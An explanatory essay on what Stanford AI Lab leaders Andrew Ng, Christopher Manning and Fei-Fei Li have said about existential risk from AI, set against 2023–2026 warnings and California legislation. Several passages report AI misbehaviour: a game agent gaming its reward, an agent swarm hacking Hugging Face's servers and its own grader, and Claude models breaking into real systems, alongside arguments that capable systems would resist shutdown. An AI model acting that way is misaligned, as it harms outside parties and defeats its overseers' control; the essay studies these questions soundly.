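# What leading figures of the Stanford AI Lab have said about existential risk from AI

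## The lab, its leaders and the question put to them

The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL) is the main center for technical AI research at Stanford University. John McCarthy founded it in 1963, and its members have worked on robotics, computer vision, language processing and most other branches of the field. Its directors since the early 2010s have been Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li, Christopher Manning and Carlos Guestrin. Ng, Li and Manning have all publicly given their views on whether AI could wipe out humanity. Some of their Stanford colleagues have too, in some cases only by signing a one-sentence statement in 2023. Views within this group differ a good deal.

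### The directors and the tie to HAI

Ng's term as director is the hardest to date. *Andrew Ng's homepage* lists him as director of the lab and co-founder of Coursera, the online-course company, which suggests a date of about 2012. A profile at The Conversation, written some time after autumn 2011, describes him as running a lab of 15 professors and about 150 students and postdocs. Neither gives the years of his term, but it must have ended by 2013, when Li's began. Li was director from 2013 to 2018, according to *Fei-Fei Li*, a university biography from Stanford AIMI. From January 2017 to September 2018 she was on sabbatical at Google, as a vice president and chief scientist for AI at its cloud business. Manning, who works on natural language processing, followed from 2018 to 2025, according to a notice from the Stanford AI Lab. Guestrin, a machine learning researcher who once led Apple's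 machine learning team, took over in February 2025.

SAIL is easy to confuse with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), partly because the same people built both. Li and Manning founded HAI in 2019 with the former Stanford provost John Etchemendy and the computer scientist James Landay. HAI draws on the whole university and also works on policy, economics and education. Stanford HAI's *Carlos Guestrin to Lead Stanford AI Lab* (2025) announced that SAIL was becoming a center within HAI but would continue to set its own research and teaching goals. Guestrin played down the change, saying that more than 40 of SAIL's core faculty already took part in HAI or had research money from it.

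In a second reorganization, on 4 May 2026, HAI merged with Stanford Data Science, a separate initiative with its own computing cluster. The combined institute kept the HAI name, with Landay as its director. According to Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026), Li now co-chairs the institute's advisory council with John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, and advises the current president, Jonathan Levin, on AI across the university. The announcement does not mention SAIL, so the 2025 arrangement presumably stands.

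Ng and Li also have large commercial interests in AI. Ng is an adjunct professor at Stanford, and Stanford HAI's *Andrew Ng* lists him as founder of Landing AI and DeepLearning.AI and as a former chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. Li co-founded and headed World Labs, a startup working on AI for the physical world. In September 2026, the chipmaker AMD struck a deal to acquire it for $8.2 billion, according to Oreskovic (2026), *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*. A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but when critics point to the commercial motives of people who warn of extinction, it is relevant that some of the doubters have such motives too.

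### What the risk is

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. A disaster that killed millions of people would not qualify if the world then recovered. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press explainer, Veiga (2026) describes two broad kinds of scenario. In one, a self-improving AI ends up controlling people. In the other, a hostile state or group uses AI as a weapon. The first involves what researchers call loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions they do not want. The worry is about as old as the field. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning within the decade.

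The basic argument starts from an ordinary engineering problem. Developers often fail to specify the goal they really want. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gives the example of an agent trained to collect points in a racing game. Its developers assumed that collecting points would go along with winning, but the agent learned to drive in circles picking up points. This is harmless in a game. But suppose a system is better than people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion, and pursues an aim its makers did not intend. Whatever the aim is, the system is less likely to achieve it if someone switches it off or retrains it. A system that plans well would therefore tend to resist correction and gather resources as steps toward its aim. People would try to stop it and, being less capable, would probably fail.

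The argument requires that systems this capable will exist and that the flaw in their aims will survive all of the developers' testing and repair. A skeptic can dispute either premise. The machine doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone. Brookings treats AI models as tools with no purposes except those that developers build into them, yet it accepts the argument.

Three questions tend to get mixed up in public debate:

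- Could such a catastrophe happen at all?
- If so, how soon?
- Does it deserve effort now, compared with present harms such as disinformation, bias, job loss and the concentration of power?

An answer to one of these questions settles little about the others. Brookings calls the problem of unintended aims real and unsolved, but considers superintelligence remote and concludes that most effort should go to more urgent harms. Someone who agreed about the timing could still want a large research program today, because a solution might take decades to find. Brookings reports that Ng "is reputed to have said" in 2015 that the worry is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That comparison concerns timing and priority, and leaves open whether the feared outcome could ever happen.

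Judgments about timing also become outdated much faster than the rest. In July 2025 Brookings supported its view with a survey by a professional association of AI researchers, in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. It added that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a normal human technician. That second claim was outdated after about a year. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. None of this affects the racing-game problem.

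### The warnings that drew them out

The Stanford figures have mostly spoken about extinction in response to bursts of public argument about it. The first burst came in 2014 and 2015, while Li was running SAIL. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, with Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, warned of machines that could out-invent researchers and out-manipulate leaders. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, but its long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, issued similar warnings in the same two years.

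Nearly a decade later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. ChatGPT had been out for four months. The letter asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization", but a person could share that fear and still think the pause useless. Looking back in 2026, Amodei took roughly that position. He said that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

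The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published its Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several Stanford professors signed too. The statement presupposes that the risk exists but gives no date, probability or account of how extinction would happen. It also proposes no specific action, which probably explains how company heads and their critics could sign the same text.

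The warnings of September 2026 were different because they came from inside a leading company and concerned systems already in use. On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model), announced that he was leaving the industry. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure of the race, and that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He did not call the work fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right.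 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Amodei's essay followed on Saturday 12 September. Besides the speed-up in AI research, he cited an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei said the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Veiga notes that some observers replied that people had switched off some of the guardrails beforehand. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

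People have often cited that forecast alongside Hubinger's, but the two concern different outcomes. Amodei's date was for damage of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, a catastrophe well short of extinction, though he expected the possible damage to grow from there. He also proposed something milder than a pause. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development should be slower than it could be, without stopping, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

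Critics focused on who was giving the warning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and objected to letting the industry police itself. This is a good reason not to let Amodei set the pace, but it has little bearing on whether the agents did what he described. The International AI Safety Report for 2026, on which over 100 independent experts advised, described the danger itself in less alarming terms. According to Veiga, it found that current systems showed early signs of some relevant abilities, though not at levels that would enable a loss of control, and called the likelihood and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

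### How to tell what someone thinks

Evidence of what a computer scientist thinks about human extinction is scattered and varies widely in quality. The best is text that the person wrote and published under their own name, such as Amodei's essay or Hubinger's post. Such text establishes exactly what the person said, but not why they said it. Fortune notes that skeptics have seen the companies' talk of danger as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt, and his denial is somewhat credible because he was quitting.

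Interviews also give a person's own words, but an interviewer chooses the questions and an editor usually cuts the answers. In Stanford University's *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI’s next era* (2026), a question-and-answer piece about the merger, Li describes her advisory role as one of "stewardship and connection" and defends open science. She doesn't mention extinction, but nobody asked her about it, so her silence is not evidence of her view.

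News reports are less reliable than they look when they paraphrase, and occasionally when they quote. Veiga's explainer prints the 2023 statement in quotation marks but omits several words from the middle. It also credits Coxon with the estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, while Stanciuc quotes Hubinger giving that figure as his own, though Coxon may have used it too. Neither slip changes the story much, but both happened when the original texts were easily available online. For a remark that someone made aloud in 2015, there may be no original text to check.

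Lecture slides preserve the speaker's wording in abbreviated form, without what the speaker added aloud. A line on a slide may be the speaker's opinion or a claim for the class to criticize. A listener's notes can record the gist of a talk, including the asides, but the wording may be the listener's. Such notes are decent evidence that a speaker dismissed or endorsed an idea, but poor evidence of the speaker's exact words.

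Of all these kinds of evidence, a signature is the most reliable for showing that someone agreed to a particular statement. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, so the people on its list almost certainly agreed to be there. But they agreed only to a single sentence, which a professor who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another who puts it at 50% could both sign in good conscience, as could people with opposite views on regulation. The center's press release went further, announcing that the coalition was establishing extinction risk as "one of the world's most important problems", but the signatories are not responsible for that phrase. A missing name is even weaker evidence of a person's views, because they may have disagreed, disliked the wording or never seen the request.

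Probability estimates should be read with similar care. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what builders and governments choose to do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If so, two people who agree about the technology can give different probabilities simply because one of them expects governments to act.

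The date of a remark also matters, because a remark from 2015 or 2023 reflects what someone thought of that year's systems, and their view may have changed since. In 2023 Amodei thought slowing down made little sense, but was calling for it three years later because the models had changed.

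## Andrew Ng and Christopher Manning: doubt that the danger is real or near

Ng and Manning both doubt that AI will wipe out humanity, though for different reasons, and Ng's have changed over time. In the 2010s Ng argued mainly that the danger was too remote to work on. Since 2023 he has said that he can't see how it could happen. Manning also sees no reason to expect an AI takeover, but he has focused more on what people will do with AI.

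### Overpopulation on Mars

Brookings attributed the Mars comparison to Ng only by repute, but Ng made it himself in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer on Quora. He repeated it in interviews and talks while he was chief scientist at Baidu. In the fullest version, an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he imagined people living on Mars hundreds of years from now and dying of its pollution. He said their deaths would matter, but nobody today could do anything useful about them. He gave the same reason for not working on how to stop AI from "turning evil".

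Several claims supported the comparison:

- Ng saw no realistic path from the software of the time to hostile software. Search engines and speech recognizers were becoming more intelligent, but intelligence is not sentience, and most people he talked to did not think the field was on its way to sentience.
- Human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had read more parallel English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.
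- AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. Ng said he didn't know when, only that it was too far off for useful work.
- Job loss was a bigger worry, because machines might displace workers faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers.

The translation example was good evidence that machines did not learn as people do. It was weaker evidence that they were far from human ability, since a machine that learns inefficiently can still catch up if it has enough text to read. Ng named another obstacle in the Quora answer. Almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labeled, and suitable data was limited. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabeled data, but wrote that nobody could predict when it would come. Manning later described such a breakthrough to van den Beukel (2023) in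 *Honorary doctor Chris Manning*. He said that in 2018 researchers found that a giant network trained to predict words in a huge body of text could do much more than predict words. Ng was arguably right that the field needed new ideas, but a very important one arrived within a few years.

Ng's uncertainty about timing also undercuts his conclusion. Krakovna (2015) reports in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* that, at a conference symposium in December 2015, he compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, instead of Mars. He argued that even superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, can't forecast five years ahead, so longer forecasts are useless. Murray Shanahan, one of the organizers, replied that someone who is completely uncertain about what happens beyond five years can't rule out general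 AI in twenty. That seems right, since nobody can know that general AI is centuries away if nobody can forecast when it will arrive.

Ng was less dismissive of safety research than the joke suggests. At the same symposium, Krakovna reports, he said that long-term safety work was not his cup of tea but that someone should be doing it. In March 2016 he told an audience that he did not object to committees studying killer robots but did not want to be on one (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He was harsher about the public debate, complaining in a 2017 talk at Stanford's business school that hype about evil AI whitewashed the more serious issue of job displacement (Lynch, 2017).

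Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had joined Hawking's warning in 2014, answered Ng by name in 2019. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. Nobody would wait until 2068 to act on an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. He also called Ng's Mars analogy false, because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are already putting huge resources into more capable AI. A closer analogy, he wrote, would be sending all of humanity there without having thought about air, water or food.

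Russell's asteroid example shows that a distant danger can still be worth working on now, so Ng's conclusion doesn't follow even if he was right about the distance. Russell also rejected the point about sentience, because the argument that machines would resist being switched off doesn't assume that they want to live. But he did not show that early work would be productive, and Ng's doubt about that is the most defensible part of his position. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's path and size, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what design a dangerous AI would have. Amodei now thinks the danger is close, but his later remark that studying the alignment of 2023's models would have been like doing psychology on bacteria gives Ng some support.

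### "I don't get it"

Ng responded to the 2023 statement on extinction risk a week later in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, a letter to readers of his newsletter. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, rather than arguing, as he had before, that the danger was far off. He accepted that AI brings bias, inaccurate outputs, job displacement and concentration of power, but expected its overall effect to be hugely positive. He cited Manning's claim that a quiet majority of AI researchers did not share the fear of extinction, and worried that the subject was distracting regulators from privacy and antitrust.

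The letter also cited earlier moral panics, including fears that elevators caused brain fever. Such examples are a reason to discount popular alarm about new technology, but they are less useful against a specific argument from people who build it. Ng noted that this wave of fear, unlike earlier ones, had support from prominent scientists. He said he had an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, and promised to talk to people who took the risk seriously.

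That June, Ng spoke with one of them, Geoffrey Hinton. Analytics India Magazine reports that they agreed on the need for AI researchers to reach a consensus, as climate scientists had on climate change. In December 2023, Ng told a US Senate forum in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* that he had spoken with many of the most prominent people worried about extinction and still saw no plausible path to it. He wrote that most of their arguments amounted to "it could happen", and that he couldn't disprove this, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead hostile aliens here.

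The complaint is fair against people who say only that a disaster is possible, but Russell's argument explains how badly specified objectives could cause one. Ng can reject a step in that argument, but he can't fairly reduce it to "it could happen".

Ng tried to test whether an AI model would kill people in pursuit of another goal. He used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which let users supply functions, small programs that the model could choose to run. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023), Ng described giving it a pretend function that would start a global nuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and added that humans were the biggest cause of them. Over numerous attempts with different prompts, GPT-4 never called the function and chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change. Ng concluded that models were smart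 enough to know that they should obey the law and avoid harm by default, and that the chance of one killing everyone by accident was "vanishingly small".

The test is decent evidence against a crude version of the worry, in which a machine follows an instruction literally because it has no idea what people would mind, since GPT-4 evidently had some idea. But the conclusion goes far beyond the experiment. Ng didn't say how many attempts he made, and even if they had been independent random trials, he would have needed about 3,000 without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. He also gave GPT-4 a plainly catastrophic option, which is the easiest kind to refuse, and the model had no long task to carry out and no ability to resist anyone. The experiment shows little about a more capable system that causes harm through a series of steps that each look reasonable.

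Ng partly credited the models' good behavior to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly. If he is right, that behavior came partly from deliberate work on making AI do what people want, which fits poorly with his earlier view that it was too soon for such work to be useful.

### One in ten million

The Senate statement also contains a calculation. Ng proposed a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that breaks an event into steps and multiplies their probabilities. For an AI takeover that ends in extinction within 100 years, he used three:

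| Step | Ng's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | less than 1 in 1,000 |
| Other leading AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it | less than 1 in 100 |
| The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone | less than 1 in 100 |

The product is 1 in 10 million. At that rate this kind of catastrophe would happen about once in a billion years.

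Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which makes a large difference here. Suppose a leading system goes rogue because a standard training method has a hidden flaw. Its competitors have probably used the same method, so they are much more likely than usual to fail too. A system that nobody is stopping also has more time to acquire dangerous means. As an illustration, keeping Ng's first number but changing the other two to 1 in 2 and 1 in 10 gives 1 in 20,000, 500 times his result. His estimate also counts only human extinction, so it leaves out a permanent loss of control that people survive.

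Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, but he said he believed the risk of this scenario was vanishingly small. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) presents the figure as his odds of AI causing human extinction, a broader risk than the one he estimated.

Ng took deliberate misuse more seriously. In the December letter he called it the main doomsday risk that deserves more study and gave biological weapons as the key example. He doubted that AI had changed much so far, because an attack requires planning, experiments, manufacturing and release. If AI speeds up only a part that takes 10% of the effort, at least 90% of the effort remains. He also asked Congress to fund government agencies to work out catastrophic scenarios and estimate how likely they are, so his position is more open to evidence than his slogans suggest.

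### Who gains from the fear

Ng's other main argument is that some of those who warn of extinction stand to gain from the fear. In October 2023 he said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, and were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He expected this fear to lead to licensing rules that would crush innovation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). In the Senate statement he added that non-profits use such fears to raise money and that individuals earn speaking fees, but he granted that some of the people involved were sincere.

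Ng prefers to regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself. He compared AI models to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can go into a dangerous medical device, so he argued that governments should regulate medical devices and not horsepower. The comparison works well for bias in lending or false medical claims. Applying it to loss of control assumes that models, like motors, don't pursue goals, when the worry is that a large enough model might, whatever product it is in.

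Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. His departure shows that the fear isn't only a corporate product, but Ng could accept that and still say that some companies exploit it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, disputes this narrower charge, arguing that the company leaders who now give these warnings were giving them before they had AI companies, and that researchers with no company ties are just as worried. That history is hard to explain as a plan to capture regulators, though neither it nor Hinton's departure shows whether the danger is real. Companies could still use a sincere belief to get rules that suit them, so Ng's warning about licensing is worth taking seriously.

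Ng repeated the charge in September 2026. According to Constantin, he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of existential risk were "much more science fiction than science", and that the industry was again stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation. Amodei's essay is consistent with that account, since it proposed rules and came from the head of a leading company. But Coxon, whose warning began the wave, was leaving the industry, and Constantin found that the many posts that followed looked like imitation rather than coordination. She also writes that Europe had already settled the argument in law, because the EU's AI Act lists loss of control alongside the engineering risks Ng wants prioritized, though requiring companies to assess a risk doesn't establish how likely it is.

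Ng's view of jobs also seems to have shifted. In the 2010s he argued that worrying about extinction distracted from the urgent problem of job loss. On 12 May 2026, according to the newsletter Savvy Monk, he posted a detailed argument against what he calls the "jobpocalypse", the idea that AI will soon destroy the job market. A person can reject that idea and still expect painful job losses, but Ng's earlier argument is harder to make while telling people that fears about jobs are exaggerated too.

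### Manning: worry about people with power

Manning gave his view in January 2023, before either of that year's public statements, when the University of Amsterdam awarded him an honorary doctorate. Van den Beukel, writing for the university's magazine Folia, asked him about Elon Musk's claim that AI is the greatest existential threat to humanity. Manning said that several prominent people, "all white men by the way", wanted to talk about AI taking over the planet, and added, "I see no reason why this would happen." He thought the obsession with superintelligence took energy away from existing problems.

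Unlike Ng in the Mars interview, Manning did not base his doubt on the limits of machines. In the same conversation he said he expected computers to eventually understand language fully, though perhaps only after robots connect with the world much more actively. He therefore seems to think that very capable systems are possible but wouldn't necessarily take over. That position is coherent, but he gave no argument in the interview for why a takeover wouldn't follow, and who the worried people are has no bearing on whether they are right.

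Manning returned to the subject in *NLP, linguistics, and philosophy*, the closing lecture of his 2024 Stanford course on language processing. In his slides, he asked whether everyone will lose their jobs and whether a handful of technology giants will take almost all the money. He then asked whether people should fear an imminent "singularity", which he defined as machines having general intelligence beyond human level, and whether it would threaten human survival. He followed these questions with a slide of critics, including the AI researcher François Chollet, who called extinction arguments conjecture. That slide is labeled as coming from another presentation, so the words are not Manning's, but he chose to show the critics and no slide gives the other side.

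The lecture then moves to disinformation and other present harms, and to a line that appears to be Manning's own: "Worry about what people and organizations with power will use AI to do". It ends with a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan about a future in which a very few people hold awesome technological powers and the public can no longer set its own agenda. Manning's concern is related to existential risk, because if a small group used AI to take permanent control of everyone else, humanity could lose its future even if the machines obeyed every order.

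He developed the point in a talk on 23 April 2025 at a workshop in Singapore on the safety of large models. Stanford Linguistics' *Manning in Singapore* (2025) confirms the date and the title, "Large Model Safety: The Narrow Path between Cavalier Building and Paralyzing Fear". According to a listener's notes, which may not use his exact words, he sorted risks into three groups: those that direct safety measures can reduce, such as harmful requests and made-up facts; those that could make society unstable; and "science fiction" or existential risks.

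Manning reportedly considered social instability the least discussed of these and thought the field should be very concerned about it. As AI becomes cheaper and better, it can replace more labor, so owners of capital earn a larger share of income. Wealth then concentrates while displaced workers take time to find new jobs, which could lead to unrest and violence. He was much firmer about the singularity than in the slides. According to the notes, he didn't expect one this decade or next, and perhaps not ever, and thought any such change would take decades. He also criticized people who underestimate language models, so he wasn't dismissing the technology in general.

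### The forecasts and incidents of 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asked a panel how far off the kind of AI that people worry about might be. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts of when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

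These dates conflict with Ng's "hundreds of years", since they put the milestone about a quarter of a century away, nearer than Russell's asteroid was when he wrote about it. They fit Manning's view much better, because both medians fall after the 2030s. But half of the experts gave 2050 or earlier, and the condition excludes the possibility that the milestone comes after 2100 or never. The panel also answered before the speed-up that Amodei dates to the summer. Since the question was about ability at work, the answers don't show whether such systems would escape human control.

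Direct evidence of how AI models behave now bears on whether a path to the danger exists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

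This counts against Ng's 2023 claim that models know to obey the law and avoid harm by default. It also shows that the point about sentience was irrelevant, as Russell had argued, because the models did real damage by continuing with an assigned task. GPT-4 had refused an obviously monstrous action in a pretend scenario, whereas the Claude models took actions that would have been acceptable in a pretend scenario and failed to respond properly to signs that the situation was real.

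The cases are still far from extinction. People had assigned the hacking and made the configuration mistake, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. Ng's calculation begins with a model adopting a goal of its own that requires harming people, and no model did so here. The incidents make it much easier to see how present software could lead to serious accidents. Someone who shares Manning's main worry could point out that people had trained and directed the models to break into computers.

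## Fei-Fei Li: human responsibility and present harms first

Li shares Manning's worry about what people with power will do with AI, but she is less dismissive of extinction risk than he and Ng are. She accepts it as a fair subject for discussion but wants work on present harms to come first.

### A tool with human values

Li calls her approach human-centered AI. In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, a spring 2024 interview with Issues in Science and Technology, she said this approach starts from recognizing that AI is a tool and that tools "don't have independent values". In her view, a tool serves the values of the people who make and use it, so those people are responsible for the results. She described this responsibility as three rings. The innermost is the individual, whose dignity, job and creative work AI can strengthen or damage. The next is the community, where AI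 can help people or deepen bias. The outermost is society, where AI can speed up the search for cures but also spread disinformation and disrupt the labor market.

Li resists talking about AI as if it had a future of its own. When an interviewer asked what worried her most about AI's future, she replied that the future is humanity's, and that nobody talks about the future of electricity or steam. She said that when she feels low about it, the reasons are people's irresponsibility, their distortion of what the technology is, and the unfair play of power and money around it.

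These views don't rule out that AI could cause a catastrophe. In MIT Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says*, from November 2023, Li said of Hinton's fears, "I absolutely respect that," and added that people should discuss them. But she considered other risks more urgent and called those catastrophic too, giving as examples misinformation, disruption of work, bias and invasions of privacy.

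She also worried that science outside the companies was falling behind, because a single large model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a university could pay. She wanted the US government to fund laboratories similar to CERN, the European physics center, and a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for academic and nonprofit researchers. In the 2024 interview she compared AI to ibuprofen. Most people don't know how the drug works, but they trust it because public and private researchers have tested it. She wanted public institutions to test AI too, and said HAI was already comparing language models but had too little money to do it well.

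This is a good argument even for someone who cares only about extinction. If nobody outside the companies can afford to study a frontier model, nobody can check a company's claims about whether the model will stay under control.

### The conversation with Hinton

Li and Hinton shared a stage for the first time on 4 October 2023 in Toronto, according to Radical Ventures' *Approaching the Future*. Both had contributed to the technology they were now worried about. In 2012, Hinton's students had used Li's image collection, ImageNet, to demonstrate the power of neural networks.

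In CP24's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says the world is heeding warnings* (2023), Hinton made the usual argument that a system cleverer than people would seek control as a step toward almost any goal. He concluded that people have to find out how to stop such systems from ever wanting control.

Li said she had become "personally anxious" around 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A company had paid for the personal information of about 87 million Facebook users, and campaigners used it to target American voters. The scandal made her realize that "we've got so many catastrophic risks". She was still hopeful, but according to University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li draw thousands to talk about responsible AI*, she felt an urgent sense of responsibility rather than "delusional optimism". She called for investment in public institutions to guide the technology.

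Li and Hinton agreed that the public was starting to listen, but they had different catastrophes in mind. In the Cambridge Analytica case, people misused software that worked as they intended, whereas Hinton was describing software that stops doing what its users want. Neither news account includes a reply from Li to Hinton's argument, though both are short and she may have given one on stage.

### When the tool acts on its own

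Li's idea of AI as a tool combines a claim about who is responsible with a claim about how the system behaves. It is hard to dispute that the people who build and release an AI system should answer for any damage it does. But people can be fully responsible for something they no longer control, as an owner is for an escaped tiger.

The claim about behavior is much weaker, because a system whose values come from people may still not follow its user's direction. The racing-game agent's aim came entirely from people, but it wasn't the one they intended.

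Li has also argued that AI is a physical system that runs in data centers and depends on human society. That is true, and it gives people a means of control, because a data center's owner can cut the power. But this works only if the owner notices the problem in time and the software isn't running anywhere else. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and the botnet that Amodei feared would run on machines with many different owners.

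She doesn't appear to have answered the argument about control directly. The closest she came before September 2026 may be a podcast with Dawn Nakagawa of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, which 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026) published in Chinese translation. Li said she had seen no clear evidence that a machine learning model has the kind of awareness people have. She said today's models learn patterns from data and predict from them, and that mathematics can explain the results. This is a reasonable answer to Nakagawa's question, which was about consciousness, but it doesn't address control, because every move of a chess program also has a mathematical explanation and the program still beats the people who wrote it.

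The problem also applies to Li's own research at World Labs, which builds world models that represent three-dimensional space. *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (小小, 2026), a Chinese write-up of an interview with Bloomberg, reports that Li described one kind of world model as a planner, which would let a robot work out that it should pick up a cup and put it somewhere else. As a system does more of the planning, its user's intentions determine less of what happens, and it becomes less like a hammer or a steam engine.

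### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Li's best-known intervention in lawmaking was an article in Fortune on 6 August 2024 opposing SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to keep the ability to shut a model down.

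Li thought the bill was well meant but harmful. She objected that it would hold a model's original developer responsible for what other people did with it, which would make developers hesitate to release open models. She thought the shutdown rule would make them more reluctant. She also complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. She said she supported AI legislation in general, and she didn't argue that the disasters were impossible. Ng, by contrast, rejected the idea of regulating the technology instead of its applications.

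Her strongest objection concerned open models. The bill would barely have affected universities directly, because hardly any could train a $100 million model, but they study and adapt the models that companies release. Her point about shutdown was weaker, because Wiener had already amended the bill to apply that rule only to copies under the developer's control. Her complaint about deepfakes was weaker still, since legislators can address different problems in separate bills.

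Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He asked Li to help find a better approach, along with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The three led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders evaluate models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of incidents.

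The group also asked lawmakers to consider risks that nobody has yet observed. It argued that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm without seeing one explode. It was unsure whether the most extreme warnings about AI are right, but wrote that if they are, doing nothing now would have extremely serious consequences.

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, partly on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which include a model evading its developer's or user's control. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and employees who report risks are protected. The law also requires planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster of the kind Li had long wanted, though SB 1047 had included that plan too.

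Most of the record suggests that Li did not change her mind between opposing one bill about catastrophes and helping bring about another. In her article, she attacked SB 1047's methods, and the working group chose disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports instead. All three produce evidence, which she had asked for when she compared AI to ibuprofen.

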